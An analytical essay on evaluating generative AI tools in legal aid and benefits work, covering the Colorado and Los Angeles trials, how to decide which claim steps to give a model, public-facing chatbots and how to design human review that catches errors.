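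*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for writing these questions. The team developed it with the Colorado Department of Labor and Employment and the US Department of Labor. They had watched adjudicators and found that many kept personal banks of questions, for instance in Excel, and copied and edited them for each claim.

The tool uses one model to read the claim and suggest topics to follow up, such as "accusation of falling asleep on night shift". The adjudicator picks from these topics and can add instructions, and a second model drafts the questions. The adjudicator then edits, deletes or adds questions before finalising the list.

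Both models are versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. The agency required claimants' data to stay inside its secure system, which ruled out the stronger models that companies host on their own servers. To compensate, the researchers trained Llama further on 46,000 examples from claims handled by adjudicators whom managers considered among the most experienced. Before training, they used a larger model to tidy the wording of the questions.

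Eight adjudicators worked on a sample of 200 old claims in which the employee had quit. Each adjudicator alternated between weeks with and without the tool, and the starting condition was chosen at random. The researchers gave each claim to four adjudicators, two using the tool and two not. This let them compare drafts for the same claim and also compare each adjudicator's work with and without the tool, which matters when some adjudicators write much better questions than others. The trial produced 788 drafts.

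Six people from the agency's quality-assurance team and senior management then judged the drafts in pairs. For each pair, they saw the claim and chose the better questionnaire to send, without knowing who or what had written either one. Their 1,598 comparisons also included drafts by the model alone and the questionnaires the agency had originally sent for those claims.

The tool saved an average of four seconds per draft. If the tool had no effect, a difference at least that large would still appear about 80% of the time (p=0.8). Adjudicators finished slightly more of the easy claims very quickly, but on complicated ones they spent as long editing the draft as they saved by not writing it. The reviewers had no significant preference between drafts written with and without the tool (p=0.37). With only eight adjudicators, the trial could have missed a modest effect, but it gives an agency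 no reason to expect the large savings that vendors advertise.

With the tool, the average questionnaire grew from 3.8 questions to 4.3. Adjudicators followed up on 87% of claims with or without it, so it did not lead them to send questions when none were necessary, as the researchers had worried it might.

The adjudicators nonetheless liked the tool. All eight rated it very or somewhat useful, and six said they would use it regularly. They were less sure that it saved time. Half believed it did, while one wrote, "I am not sure if it was really much of a timesaver." The timings do not show that it saved time on average. The legal-aid workers who reported higher productivity in Chien and Kim's study could also have been mistaken.

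Adjudicators showed little sign of automation bias. They sent the model's draft unchanged 22% of the time and discarded almost all of it only 1% of the time. The reviewers strongly preferred the edited drafts to the model's own (p<0.001), so human review clearly improved the output in Colorado. They also preferred questionnaires that adjudicators had written unaided to those the model had written alone.

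The two adjudicators who said the tool often helped them find topics they would otherwise have missed did much better with it. They asked roughly one more question per claim, and reviewers strongly preferred the drafts they wrote with the tool (p<0.001). Their questionnaires were worse than their colleagues' without the tool but as good with it.

If this result holds up, it matters a great deal to claimants, because the quality of the questions would depend less on which adjudicator got the file. But it rests on two people, whom the researchers grouped by their survey answers after using the tool. An adjudicator whose drafts had gone well with the tool would be more likely to say that it had helped. Magesh and colleagues suggest that the tool may help less experienced adjudicators, which would fit with the larger gains among weaker students in the GPT-4 drafting trial, but they did not identify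 these two by years of experience.

### What a before-and-after comparison would have shown

An agency that buys software usually has no control group. It introduces the tool, compares the new work with the old and attributes the improvement to the tool. The Colorado data show what can go wrong, because the reviewers also compared the trial's questionnaires with those the agency had originally sent:

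| Compared with the original questionnaire | New one preferred | Original preferred | Comparisons | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 54% | 31% | 90 | 0.1 |
| Adjudicator without the tool | 56% | 26% | 105 | 0.001 |

In the remaining comparisons the reviewers had no preference. Staff without the tool improved on the original questions at least as much as the model did, so an agency can't conclude from the model's row alone that the tool writes better questions than its staff do. Reviewers also rated drafts written with the tool about the same as drafts written without it, so the drafts written with the tool would probably have beaten the originals too. A before-and-after study would have attributed that whole improvement to the tool.

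The mistake is easier to see as a sum:

**change since the old work = effect of the tool + effect of everything else that changed**

A before-and-after comparison measures the combined effect of the tool and everything else that changed. A randomised control group experiences those other changes without the tool, so subtracting its results from the tool group's results leaves the effect of the tool.

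Magesh and colleagues suggest three things that may have changed in Colorado. The eight adjudicators may have been better than average, because the agency did not choose them at random. They also had no backlog to clear, and the trial's website put the relevant information in one place. Finally, they may have taken more care because they knew researchers were studying them (the Hawthorne effect). The first possibility is especially plausible because the researchers excluded any claim that one of the eight had originally handled, so other people had completed all the original questionnaires.

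Magesh and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion than this evidence supports. They write that the model performs about as well as an experienced adjudicator in ideal conditions, and so would probably improve quality in practice, especially during a surge of claims. But their reviewers preferred the unaided adjudicators to the model. They also describe the model as significantly better than the original questionnaires, although the p-value was 0.1, above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

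Still, if the randomised trial gave the control group more time and better information than adjudicators normally have, it may have understated how much the tool would help a tired official with a long queue. The before-and-after comparison probably overstates the tool's benefit. To measure the benefit under ordinary conditions, the agency would have to randomise access to the tool during its normal work.

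In Los Angeles, too, comparing the court's review only with that of students using the tool would overstate how much the tool helps protect debtors. Six of the sampled requests for default judgment had major defects, and the court rejected none of them. Students with the tool caught 82% of the major defects they saw, but students without it caught 73%. Most of the improvement therefore came from something else, probably the on-screen checklist, the training and the extra time.

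A court could provide a checklist and more time for review without buying AI. Unaided students spent a little under six minutes per case on the seven requirements, about two minutes longer than the court's attorneys spend now. Across 30,000 requests, the extra time comes to about 900 hours a year, roughly half a full-time job. The attorneys may need more or less time than the students, but the right comparison for the tool is a checklist plus half a full-time job.

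Claims of savings without a control group are common in this field. In StateTech's *Ohio Uses Generative AI to Simplify Unemployment Policies, Improve Call Reviews* (2026), state officials say that AI cut the time unemployment adjudicators spend researching a 470-page policy manual and the state's laws. That may well be true, since these tools are good at looking things up in long documents. But working out how much of the saving came from the AI would require knowing how research times changed for similar staff who did not have it. Magesh and colleagues report that vendors who demonstrated products during their project talked almost entirely about speed and hardly mentioned the quality of decisions.

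The Colorado project later won a national award for AI in government. Stanford Law School's *Stanford RegLab and Colorado Labor Department Receive Award for AI Adjudication Tool* explains that the project stood out for its evaluation. The award alone is therefore not evidence that the tool works. Daniel Ho, who directs the Stanford lab behind the project, told its funder that evaluation separates useful tools from "AI snake oil" (RegLab, 2026).

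### Why the results differ

The two trials differed in the task, the people, the time available and the model, so their headline results cannot show which of these differences mattered. Patterns within each trial are more informative because most other conditions stayed the same.

Ease of checking is the best-supported explanation for the time savings. In the Los Angeles trial, the same students used the same tool on seven requirements, and the savings varied widely. Savings were around 30% or more where a student would otherwise have had to search many pages for one fact, such as the date of last payment. With the tool, the student could click a citation and confirm the date in seconds. Savings were smaller, and not statistically significant, for proof that the debtor agreed to the debt, which is usually in one obvious place, and for the record of ownership, which takes some reasoning even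 after the student has found the documents. The researchers came up with this explanation after seeing the results, and it does not fit perfectly, since checking the request against the complaint needs little searching but the tool still cut the time by 24%.

Nothing comparable was available in Colorado. No page in the file can confirm that a suggested question is the right one to ask. To judge whether the model has found the most important issue, the adjudicator has to read the claim and think about what is missing, which is most of the work of writing the questions. That would explain why editing used up the time saved on complicated claims. Nielsen (2025) found that, in the student trial, highlighting and summaries together saved less time than highlighting alone, perhaps because the summary was one more thing to read.

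The task also mattered, since default review has fixed requirements with right answers. Karin Schwartz, a California judge, argues in *Can AI reduce the work it creates?* (2026) that much of this review is structured enough for a specialised tool, provided the tool links to the underlying record so the court can check its work. She also warns that a mistake built into a court-wide tool would recur far more consistently than one judge's mistake. Because default review follows fixed rules, one badly written rule could affect thousands of cases.

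Improvement is also easier to measure when a task has right answers. The Los Angeles team could count errors, while the Colorado team had to rely on which questionnaire a reviewer preferred. Reviewers can reasonably disagree about that, which can hide a small effect. Some of the difference between the trials' results may come from how the teams measured improvement.

The reviewers' skill relative to the model's probably explains much of the difference in quality. In Los Angeles, the tool was more accurate than the unaided students on every requirement, so students who followed it usually improved. Their accuracy rose most on the date of last payment and the written-off balance, where the tool's lead over them was largest. In Colorado, the unaided adjudicators were better than the model, so they had little to learn from its drafts, and the two who improved were those whose own work had been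 weaker. If so, the students' gains could shrink when experienced court attorneys use the Default Assistant.

Neither trial varied time pressure, so neither tested its effect. Colorado's adjudicators had no backlog, and the Los Angeles students typically finished well within their ten minutes. The court rejected none of the six requests with major defects, which suggests that reviewers with four minutes miss things that slower reviewers catch. This does not show whether the tool would help hurried reviewers or whether they would just accept its recommendations. The Los Angeles team is planning a year-long study at the court, which could answer that question and show how reliance on the tool changes as reviewers get used to it. In August, Stanford University (2026) announced new funding for the next stage of its work with the court.

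The strength of the model is the hardest explanation to assess. GPT-4.1 is much more capable than Llama 3 8B, and a stronger model might have drafted questions that needed less editing. It might also have outperformed the adjudicators, so that following its suggestions would have improved their work. But a better model would not make questions easier to check, so the time savings might still be small. Colorado could test part of this without a new trial, because it still has the 200 claims and the adjudicators' drafts. It could run a newer open model on the same claims inside its own system and ask the quality-assurance team to compare the results blind. If the team preferred the new model's questions to those the adjudicators wrote unaided, the agency would have good reason to repeat the trial.

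## Choosing which steps of a claim to give to the model

The Los Angeles tool saved the most time where students could confirm a fact with a click, and the Colorado tool saved none on questions that adjudicators had to think through anyway. Each tool covered only one stage of a claim. An organisation that handles the whole claim should decide separately for each step whether to use the model, because a tool that is useful for sorting documents may be a bad choice for deciding whom to turn away.

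### Five questions about each step

Confidentiality can rule out a step from the start. Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice*, interviewed 17 people who work or have worked in public defence, which provides lawyers for people accused of crimes who cannot pay. Two of them explained that prosecutors hand over some sensitive evidence only if the defence agrees not to put it into AI systems. If staff may use the documents with the tool, the organisation can ask five questions:

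1. Does the law reserve the act to a qualified person? If so, the model may help prepare it, but that person has to do it.
2. Is checking cheaper than doing? If not, staff should do the step themselves.
3. Would the reviewer see an error? If not, the reviewer has to work from the original documents.
4. Can someone undo the error before a deadline? If not, a person must approve the output before it takes effect.
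5. Who is harmed? An error that costs a client her benefit calls for stricter control than one that wastes a paralegal's afternoon.

The first question is whether the law allows the model to do the step, because the answer can settle the matter and is easy to get wrong. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) summarises an Ohio case in which a company drafted a court pleading for two homeowners facing foreclosure and told them to file it themselves. This was unauthorised practice of law under Ohio's bar rules, although the company never appeared in court. The case ended in a consent decree that permanently barred the company from drafting pleadings for Ohio residents and required it to refund its $995 fee. A draft that is acceptable when a lawyer reviews and files it may therefore be unlawful when a tool gives it straight to the client.

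How long a check takes depends on what the reviewer has to confirm. If a tool finds the moment in a police video when an officer reads a suspect his rights, a lawyer can confirm it in seconds, but if the tool finds no such moment, the lawyer has to watch the whole video to be sure. In the worker's case, a paralegal can quickly open three text messages that a tool has flagged, but has to read the whole month to know there isn't a fourth. A month of messages is short enough to read, but without a tool, most of 200 hours of video may realistically go unwatched, so even an imperfect search could help.

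The form of the output partly determines whether a reviewer can see an error. *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (Swoopes, Gu and Glassman, 2025) describes interviews with 22 legal professionals about prototypes designed to help people notice, judge and recover from an AI's mistakes. An ordinary summary makes omissions hard to notice. One prototype keeps the full text and fades the less important words, so a lawyer can still see that a clause contains "shall" rather than "will".

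Whether a mistake causes a missed deadline can matter more than how large the mistake is. The worker's representative can correct a badly worded argument at the hearing, but if the organisation files the appeal on the eleventh day in a state that allows ten, the argument may never be considered.

### The worker's claim, step by step

The table applies these questions to the worker's claim. To cover every step, suppose that her doctor's note is in Spanish and that her former employer has offered money to settle a related dispute about the shift change.

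| Step | What the model may do | Human control | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Give staff the gist of the note | A bilingual person approves any version that the client or tribunal will rely on | A reviewer who reads only English cannot see the error |
| Document summary | Point staff to pages worth reading | A paralegal checks it against the originals and reads a short file in full | Omissions leave nothing to check |
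| Intake triage | Sort calls by subject and urgency | A person watches and can step in, and treats an unknown mailing date as urgent | A mistake is reversible only while there is time to appeal |
| Eligibility | Recommend accepting or refusing | A person approves every refusal and staff recheck acceptances when they open the file | Nobody else is likely to notice a wrong refusal |
| Chronology | List events with a link to the source of each | A paralegal approves each entry and looks for missing events | Links make the entries quick to check |
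| Legal research | Suggest statutes and decisions | A reviewer opens every source before anyone relies on it | A real case may not support the point |
| Appeal draft | Draft the argument for the hearing | A paralegal checks it against the file and the supervising lawyer approves it | Checking a long draft can be cheaper than writing one |
| Advice on settlement | Suggest questions for the lawyer to consider | A lawyer gives the advice | The answer depends on what the client wants |
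| Filing | Assemble the documents and propose a deadline | A person works out the date independently and files | A late appeal may be impossible to rescue |

An organisation with different staff or documents could reasonably change some of these judgements. For example, the notice of appeal may be so short that the net-saving formula shows no benefit from using a model.

Errors also pass from one step to the next. If the summary omits the doctor's note, a chronology built from the summary will omit it too, and so will the draft. A supervising lawyer who compares the draft with the chronology will find that they agree. Approving each step separately would not catch the omission unless someone checked the original file.

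For the steps that depend most on judgement, a model can generate questions for people to answer. UBC News' *Using AI to support law students and expand access to justice* (2026) describes a tool like this at the University of British Columbia, which in February 2026 was preparing to test it at its Indigenous Community Legal Clinic. A law student enters the facts of a case, and the tool generates questions about missing facts and legal issues to research. A bad question usually wastes a minute rather than ending up in the advice, as a bad answer might. But a student who treats the questions as a complete checklist could still miss an issue, and the Colorado trial suggests that generated questions are unlikely to save an organisation much time.

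### Refusals at intake

Turning someone away needs as much care as a filing, even though it looks like a minor administrative step. A person who is wrongly refused has little reason to come back, since she will probably assume that the organisation knows its own rules. By the time she finds help elsewhere, the ten days may have passed. Legal-aid organisations also turn away about half of the eligible people who ask for help, so another refusal attracts no attention.

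A tool's overall accuracy can hide this problem. In *Getting in the Door*, Steenhuis and Westermann (2024) tested eight language models in an intake system that combines fixed rules with a model to recommend whether an applicant is eligible for legal aid. The best model had an F1 score of 0.82 with few false negatives, which here are presumably eligible people the system would refuse. Newer models would probably score higher.

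The F1 score combines two measures. Precision is the share of people the tool accepts who are really eligible, and recall is the share of eligible people whom it accepts:

**F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)**

Swapping the values of precision and recall doesn't change the score, but it makes a big difference to applicants. For example, suppose two hypothetical tools each screen 1,000 applicants, 600 of whom are eligible. Tool A has 75% precision and 90% recall, while Tool B has 90% precision and 75% recall.

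| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible people accepted | 540 | 450 |
| Ineligible people accepted | 180 | 50 |
| Eligible people refused | 60 | 150 |
| F1 score | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Staff will discover most of the ineligible people when they open the files, so they will probably complain more about Tool A. Tool B will look better to them even though it wrongly refuses two and a half times as many people. An organisation that adjusts its tool in response to staff complaints could easily make it refuse more and more eligible applicants without anyone noticing.

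Few uses of a paralegal's time are likely to be as valuable as checking each refusal before approving it. Tool A refuses 280 people in total, so at five minutes each, the review would take about 23 hours. If this catches all 60 mistaken refusals, it takes about 23 minutes of review for each person who gets help they would otherwise have lost.

The tool also needs accurate information from the applicant, and some people may not give it to a machine. One interviewee told Cheong and colleagues that people want a human connection before they share their "deepest, darkest secrets". The worker may not tell an automated caller her medical reason for avoiding night work, and the tool could then apply every rule correctly and still refuse her.

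### What practitioners would keep

Cheong and colleagues spoke to 16 current or former public defenders and one investigator between March 2025 and March 2026. Almost all wanted AI to help make sense of large amounts of evidence. Eight were interested in using it to find particular moments in recordings, and five in using it to remove duplicates or piece records together. One had a case with over 100,000 records, many of them duplicates.

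Interviewees were much less willing to hand over courtroom work and strategy. A lawyer can't stop in the middle of an argument to verify a suggestion, so one interviewee thought a courtroom tool would need to be almost perfectly reliable. Strategy depends on the client's wishes and on local knowledge that may not be in any document. For example, a defender in Washington, D.C., explained that clients there who are accused of minor offences usually have little reason to plead guilty, because the immediate penalties are small but a criminal record lasts. Most interviewees thought AI could help them communicate with clients, and four already used it, or were open to using it, to reword messages or summarise documents. But nearly all insisted that lawyers must still talk to clients themselves.

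These preferences broadly match the table, but they support it less than the match suggests. The sample was small and mostly self-selected, and 59% of the interviewees had never used AI professionally. Criminal defence also differs from benefits work. The worker's file has only a letter, a month of messages and a doctor's note, so her case involves very little of the task that defenders most wanted to give to AI. A legal-aid organisation may gain more from help with drafting, which the defenders considered a fairly small part of their jobs.

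The interviewees' views on checking are also hard to reconcile. They often couldn't get through all the evidence, yet they all considered human verification important, and some said they would still watch the recordings themselves. If they watched everything, the tool would save little time. Cheong and colleagues argue that telling lawyers to verify all AI output gives them little guidance, because the burden varies so much between tasks. For large files, I would go further and have the organisation decide in advance which parts nobody will check and whether it can accept errors there. Otherwise, reviewers will make that decision by accident when they run out of time.

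### Tools that answer the public directly

Some organisations already accept unchecked answers. Legal Aid of North Carolina's chatbot, the Legal Information Assistant (LIA), runs 24 hours a day, and lawyers test it but do not approve each reply. About six months after launch, the organisation had recorded some 50,000 conversations, according to Poggio, or around 270 a day.

Reviewing every conversation would be possible but expensive. At five minutes each, 50,000 conversations would take about 4,200 hours, or more than four full-time lawyers working for six months. The delay might be a bigger problem, since someone who asks about an eviction on Friday night could have to wait until Monday for an answer.

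Testing has limits too. If lawyers try 200 questions and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5% (the 95% upper confidence limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests). At that rate, 750 of the 50,000 conversations would contain an error. This estimate also assumes that the test questions resemble real ones, but LIA's users ask things the organisation did not anticipate. LIA has also switched between ChatGPT and Claude, and a good result with one model may not apply to the next.

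Bay Area Legal Services, which serves the Tampa Bay area of Florida, launched a narrower chatbot called Bailey B. for landlord-tenant problems. Staff wrote its source material in plain language, mostly at a sixth-grade reading level, and designed the chatbot to consider the controlling law first. Law360 reported in February 2026 that experienced housing lawyers had tried to trick the chatbot and that clients had also tested it. Law360 did not mention anyone approving individual answers.

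The organisation says Bailey B. gives legal information, not advice, but it also lists as a benefit that the chatbot can count a three-day legal deadline correctly. A tenant who asks when her three days end will act on the date she gets, whether the organisation calls it information or advice. If the date is wrong, she could lose her home before anyone reviews a sample of conversations.

BarefootLaw, a Ugandan non-profit, seems to have kept lawyers more involved in answering questions. In 2019 it launched Winnie, which it calls an AI lawyer, to help with about 100 legal queries a day. DSSG Fellowship's *Reducing response times to citizen legal questions across Africa*, an undated plan for a project with BarefootLaw, describes paralegals or assistant lawyers drafting replies and head lawyers approving them before they are sent. The project's software would suggest replies to the drafters,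 so each suggestion would pass through two people before reaching the public.

Other descriptions fit this arrangement. In MIT Solve's *BarefootLaw*, a prize application, the organisation calls Winnie a productivity tool and says that trained community leaders use it to connect people with the legal team. World Economic Forum's *BarefootLaw* describes trained attorneys handling specific cases with Winnie's support. But none of this shows that a lawyer approves every answer today, and BarefootLaw's head of communications told The Round Table that the organisation wanted to develop an artificial lawyer at least as proficient as a human one.

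It is also unclear how much time Winnie saves. The Round Table reported that lawyers took 72 hours on average to respond and that BarefootLaw hoped Winnie would reduce this to 24. Devex's *19 local organizations to watch* (2024) later presented the 24 hours as achievable but gave no measurements. A three-day wait for a lawyer's approval might be fine for someone writing a will, but it would leave a tenant with a three-day deadline no time to act.

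### The argument over answers nobody approves

The main argument for AI tools that the public uses directly is that many people would otherwise get no help. In *Scaling Justice*, Markovich quotes Demetrios Karis, who teaches user-experience design at Bentley University, as saying that "doing nothing is not a neutral choice." Karis compares withholding AI from people without lawyers to withholding life-saving medicine because of possible side effects. Markovich, who heads a trade association for justice technology, adds that lawyers make mistakes, leaflets go out of date and friends give bad advice, so chatbots should be compared with these sources of help.

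It is fair to compare LIA with what people would otherwise use, but that may be a general chatbot such as ChatGPT rather than no help. Markovich also reports that people already use general chatbots for legal problems, and that the best of these now routinely outperform legal chatbots built at great expense a year or two ago. LIA could still be better, because it draws on sources that lawyers have checked and belongs to an organisation that can take on a case. Its benefit is how much it improves on a general chatbot, which the organisation could measure by putting the same questions to both and having lawyers grade the answers blind.

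The main objection is that nobody catches individual errors. Claudia Johnson of Western Washington University asks what error rate is acceptable when the users are vulnerable, and reminds organisations of their duty of care. A confident wrong answer can be worse than none, because it may persuade someone to stop looking for help. The risk varies with the language and the model. *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them* (2026) found that the best locally run model it tested got most legal questions in Bangla wrong under strict scoring, and that some outputs contained fabricated citations. This result is a poor guide to the much larger models behind LIA, but it should concern any organisation that plans to run a small model itself to protect confidentiality.

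Human approval is imperfect too, as supporters can point out. The students in Los Angeles added only about one percentage point to their tool's accuracy. But a chatbot can repeat the same mistake to everyone who asks, so its mistake can affect more people than a lawyer's, which usually affects only her own clients. Michigan's automated fraud system repeated its errors in a similar way and wrongly accused unemployment claimants on a large scale.

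Markovich also argues in defence that errors in limited testing tended to be misunderstandings or overgeneralisations rather than pure fabrications, and so might be easier to detect and correct with review. I think such errors are harder to detect. Fabricated citations are the easiest errors to catch, whereas several of the public defenders found misleading summaries harder to spot. When the public uses a tool directly, only the user can notice an error, and she asked because she didn't know the answer.

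People also disagree about whether providers should have to show that a tool is safe or regulators should have to show that it causes harm. An article from Thomson Reuters criticises developed legal markets for often designing rules before there is meaningful evidence of harm. Too much caution does leave people without a useful tool in the meantime. But a lack of reported harm is weak evidence of safety when nobody reviews the answers and the people who received bad ones may never find out. Karis's comparison with medicine also supports asking providers for evidence first, since drug companies have to test their products on patients before selling them.

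The case for direct tools is strongest when they give people information that they can easily check and that leads them towards help. A chatbot could tell the worker that she can appeal, show her where to find the deadline on her letter, and give her the organisation's number. It should not calculate the deadline for her without a person checking it, or tell her that she has no case. If she believes she has no case and gives up, the chatbot has in effect refused her at intake, and the organisation may not know that she asked.

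## Designing a review that catches errors

Citizens Advice, a network of charities that gives free advice in England and Wales, uses an AI tool called Caddy to draft answers for its advisers. The public never uses Caddy directly. In its original design, a supervisor checks every draft before the adviser sees it. Supervisors already answered advisers' questions before Caddy, so the check fits into their existing job.

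### How Caddy works

Advice offices in Greater Manchester built the first version, and the UK government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI) helped develop one that other offices could use. Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* describes the steps:

1. An adviser who is helping a client types a question into the office's chat software.
2. Caddy searches two approved sources, the government website GOV.UK and Citizens Advice's own guidance, and drafts an answer with links.
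3. A supervisor reads the draft, edits it or adds context where necessary, and approves or rejects it.
4. The adviser receives the approved answer and explains it to the client.

If the supervisor rejects a draft, the adviser sees only the supervisor's comments, according to i.AI's guide *Introducing Caddy*. This rule is sensible because an adviser who has read a fluent wrong answer may remember it better than the correction.

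The supervisor's review also meets a legal requirement, because people who give immigration advice in the UK need accreditation. Stuart Pearson of Citizens Advice explained in SCVO's *Building Caddy* (2025) that Caddy complies because a supervisor working under the organisation's accreditation validates each response.

The design is weakest at the first step, because the supervisor checks the answer to the question the adviser asked, even if it was the wrong question. Suppose the warehouse worker's paralegal asks a tool like this whether someone who quits over a shift change can get unemployment benefit, but doesn't mention the doctor's note. The draft could answer that question correctly and still be wrong for the worker, and a supervisor who hasn't seen the file would have no reason to reject it.

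The Legal Aid Society in New York uses a more conversational tool, HANA, on its housing helpline. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence with a Human Touch*, Johnson describes how paralegals give HANA new facts as they learn them from the caller. This makes a missing fact less likely to lead to a wrong answer, but one call can produce several answers to check.

### What the trial measured

Citizens Advice tested Caddy in six local offices for four to six weeks. Supervisors judged 80% of Caddy's answers good enough to pass on without revision. The tool generated an answer and the supervisor returned it in about four minutes, down from ten. These appear to be the results that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Caddy* attributes to a randomised controlled trial. UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* puts the sample at more than 1,000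 calls in which advisers used Caddy.

These accounts leave out the number of advisers, the size of the control group and the margins of error. Advisers with Caddy were twice as likely to report confidence in their advice, but that could mean a rise from 10% to 20% or from 45% to 90%. They were also 1.5 times as likely to resolve the client's problem, according to the department, or to *say* they had resolved it, according to UKAuthority. UKAuthority's version is weaker evidence, because an adviser who passed on a wrong answer would probably also have thought the problem was solved.

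The 80% is the share of answers that supervisors approved, though Stanford Law School describes it as the share that were correct. Suppose supervisors reviewed 1,000 drafts and rejected 200, all of them faulty. If they caught four in five faulty drafts, they also approved 50 faulty ones. If they caught only half, they approved 200 faulty ones, a quarter of all the answers they approved. The approval rate is 80% in both cases, and it would be 100% if supervisors approved every draft without reading it.

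To find out how many errors got through, someone would have to independently check a sample of approved answers. The trial would also have needed a group using Caddy without a supervisor to show how much the review added.

### The other 20%

Stanford Law School says drafts fell short because Caddy's two websites didn't cover some specialised welfare and debt questions, and because the model struggled with advisers' vague questions. The published results do not show how many of these drafts were wrong, how many were incomplete and how many just needed better wording.

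Rejected drafts also affect the time saved. If the four minutes apply only to approved answers, and a rejected draft takes those four minutes plus the original ten, the average response takes six minutes. Citizens Advice would then save 40% of the original time instead of 60%.

A pass rate is more informative when it separates small edits from large ones. Money Advice Trust's *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters* reports on more than 500 letters that a model drafted to confirm what an adviser had told a client. Over 45% were ready to send, and another 47% needed less than two or three minutes of editing. Caddy's measure would pass less than half of these letters, but only about 8% needed substantial work.

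Supervisors could also record why they rejected each draft, since different problems need different fixes. A missing source can be fixed by adding it to the collection, and vague questions by training advisers or having the tool ask for more detail. None of these will help if the model misread a clear source.

Citizens Advice has also considered reducing review. Some advisers wanted to approve low-risk answers themselves, and in 2025 the team was exploring this for experienced staff. It also planned a bank of "100% accurate" answers that advisers could use without review. The bank would need an owner and expiry dates, because an answer that was right for one client may be wrong for another, or may become wrong when the rules change.

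*Building better frontline services*, an i.AI web page, reports that as of September 2026 more than 40 offices use Caddy and that it routes answers for human checks "when needed". That phrase may just be loose wording for the old rule, but if some answers now skip the supervisor, the trial's results do not cover them. The page also gives a 90% approval rating from advisers, which measures how much they like Caddy and isn't comparable with the 80%.

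### Evidence beside each statement

Reviewers often accept a wrong suggestion that they could have checked. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat this as a decision about whether checking is worth the effort. In their experiments, people solved mazes with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced over-reliance in hard mazes, where following the explanation was much quicker than solving the maze, but made little difference in easy ones.

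An explanation that doesn't make checking easier can do harm. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge the tone of reviews and answer questions from the US law school admission test with an AI's help. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

For the worker's appeal, the model's explanation of why she had good cause is therefore a poor aid to review. The model writes the explanation the same way it writes the draft, so it can give a plausible reason for a wrong claim. The exact passage from the statute or the text message is more useful, because the reviewer can compare it with the claim. Caddy's links help, but a supervisor who follows one to a long page still has to find the right sentence.

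dxw's *Experimenting with generative AI to support delivery officers at DfE* (2026) describes how this worked for experts at England's Department for Education. They answered policy questions from regional staff, and an assistant pointed them to specific sections of long guidance documents. It helped when the expert could combine the national rule with knowledge of local conditions. It couldn't answer questions that depended on judgement, and it saved no time where staff already knew the answer. dxw reports no measurements, but the pattern fits the Los Angeles and Colorado trials, where a tool saved time on finding things and none on deciding what to ask.

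Highlighting shows reviewers the evidence in the original document, and in the trial by Nielsen and colleagues it saved time when summaries did not. In an earlier experiment, *Effects of XAI on Legal Process* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2023), highlighting was used as an explanation alongside a machine-written summary of a complaint, and it did not change how participants divided their time. Highlights may help people get through a document they already intend to read, but not persuade them to return to one that a summary seems to have replaced. They could also draw attention away from the unmarked text, so a reviewer looking for omissions should still read some of it.

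A reviewer also needs to decide on each requirement separately, because a single approval of the whole draft makes it easy to accept one bad statement among several good ones. If a draft contains eight statements and each has a 98% chance of being right, the chance that all eight are right is only about 85%, assuming the errors are independent. For the worker's appeal, the form could have separate questions on whether the file proves the shift change, the medical reason and her attempts to stay on days. Both groups of students in the Los Angeles trial reviewed each requirement separately, so the trial didn't test whether this helps.

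### Judging before seeing the draft

Experience only partly protects reviewers from automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced group rated 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced group, the figures were 80% and 20%. Reading a scan is very different from reviewing a benefits appeal, but many of these specialists followed bad advice even in their ordinary work.

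One remedy is to have reviewers form their own view before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two other ways of slowing people down, making them wait for the AI's suggestion or ask for it. Participants chose ingredients to replace in meals to cut carbohydrates. As a group, the three designs reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did. Participants tended to like the most effective designs least, so a busy office should expect staff to look for ways around them.

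Deciding first can also make people reject good advice. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists and found that those who first recorded a provisional answer agreed less with the AI, whether or not it was right. In Los Angeles, students gained more by accepting good advice than they lost by accepting bad advice, so a strict rule to decide first could have lowered their accuracy. The rule makes more sense where the reviewer knows more than the tool, as in Colorado, or where the most likely error is something missing from the draft.

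The Minnesota trial of legal reasoning seems to support using AI early instead. Schwarcz told the American Arbitration Association podcast that students who used AI early did better later without it. But the researchers measured the students' own later work, and a student can write a better second memo without having noticed what Gemini got wrong in the first. An organisation can also divide the roles, so that the paralegal uses the model early and the supervising lawyer forms her own view before she opens the draft.

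Before reading the draft, the reviewer can spend about five minutes with the refusal letter and the file, noting the deadline, the most important facts and the argument she expects to read. If the doctor's note is on her list but not in the draft, she will notice. Writing a full draft of her own would use up the time the tool saves.

### Time and authority to reject

An organisation should estimate how many hours review will take before it buys a tool. The Legal Aid Society's helpline has 15 paralegals and three supervising attorneys, and took about 17,000 calls in a year. If each call produced one AI answer and an attorney spent three minutes checking it, review would take 850 hours a year, or about 280 per attorney. If each call produced five answers, each attorney would spend about 1,400 hours on review, which is most of a working year.

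Johnson reports that HANA shortened the calls, which had averaged more than 45 minutes. If the paralegals use the time saved to take more calls, there will be more answers to check. HANA helps paralegals consult a supervisor. This takes less of the supervisor's time than approving every answer, but it depends on the paralegal recognising when she needs help.

The reviewer must also be free to reject a draft, but the software can make rejecting harder than approving. In Caddy, a supervisor can approve a good draft with a click, but has to explain what is wrong with a bad one so that the adviser has something to use. Approving is always quicker, which puts pressure on supervisors to approve when a queue builds up. An organisation can reduce this pressure by letting the supervisor return a draft with a one-word reason and having someone else rewrite it. It also shouldn't judge supervisors by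 how many drafts they clear.

### Why confidence is a poor filter

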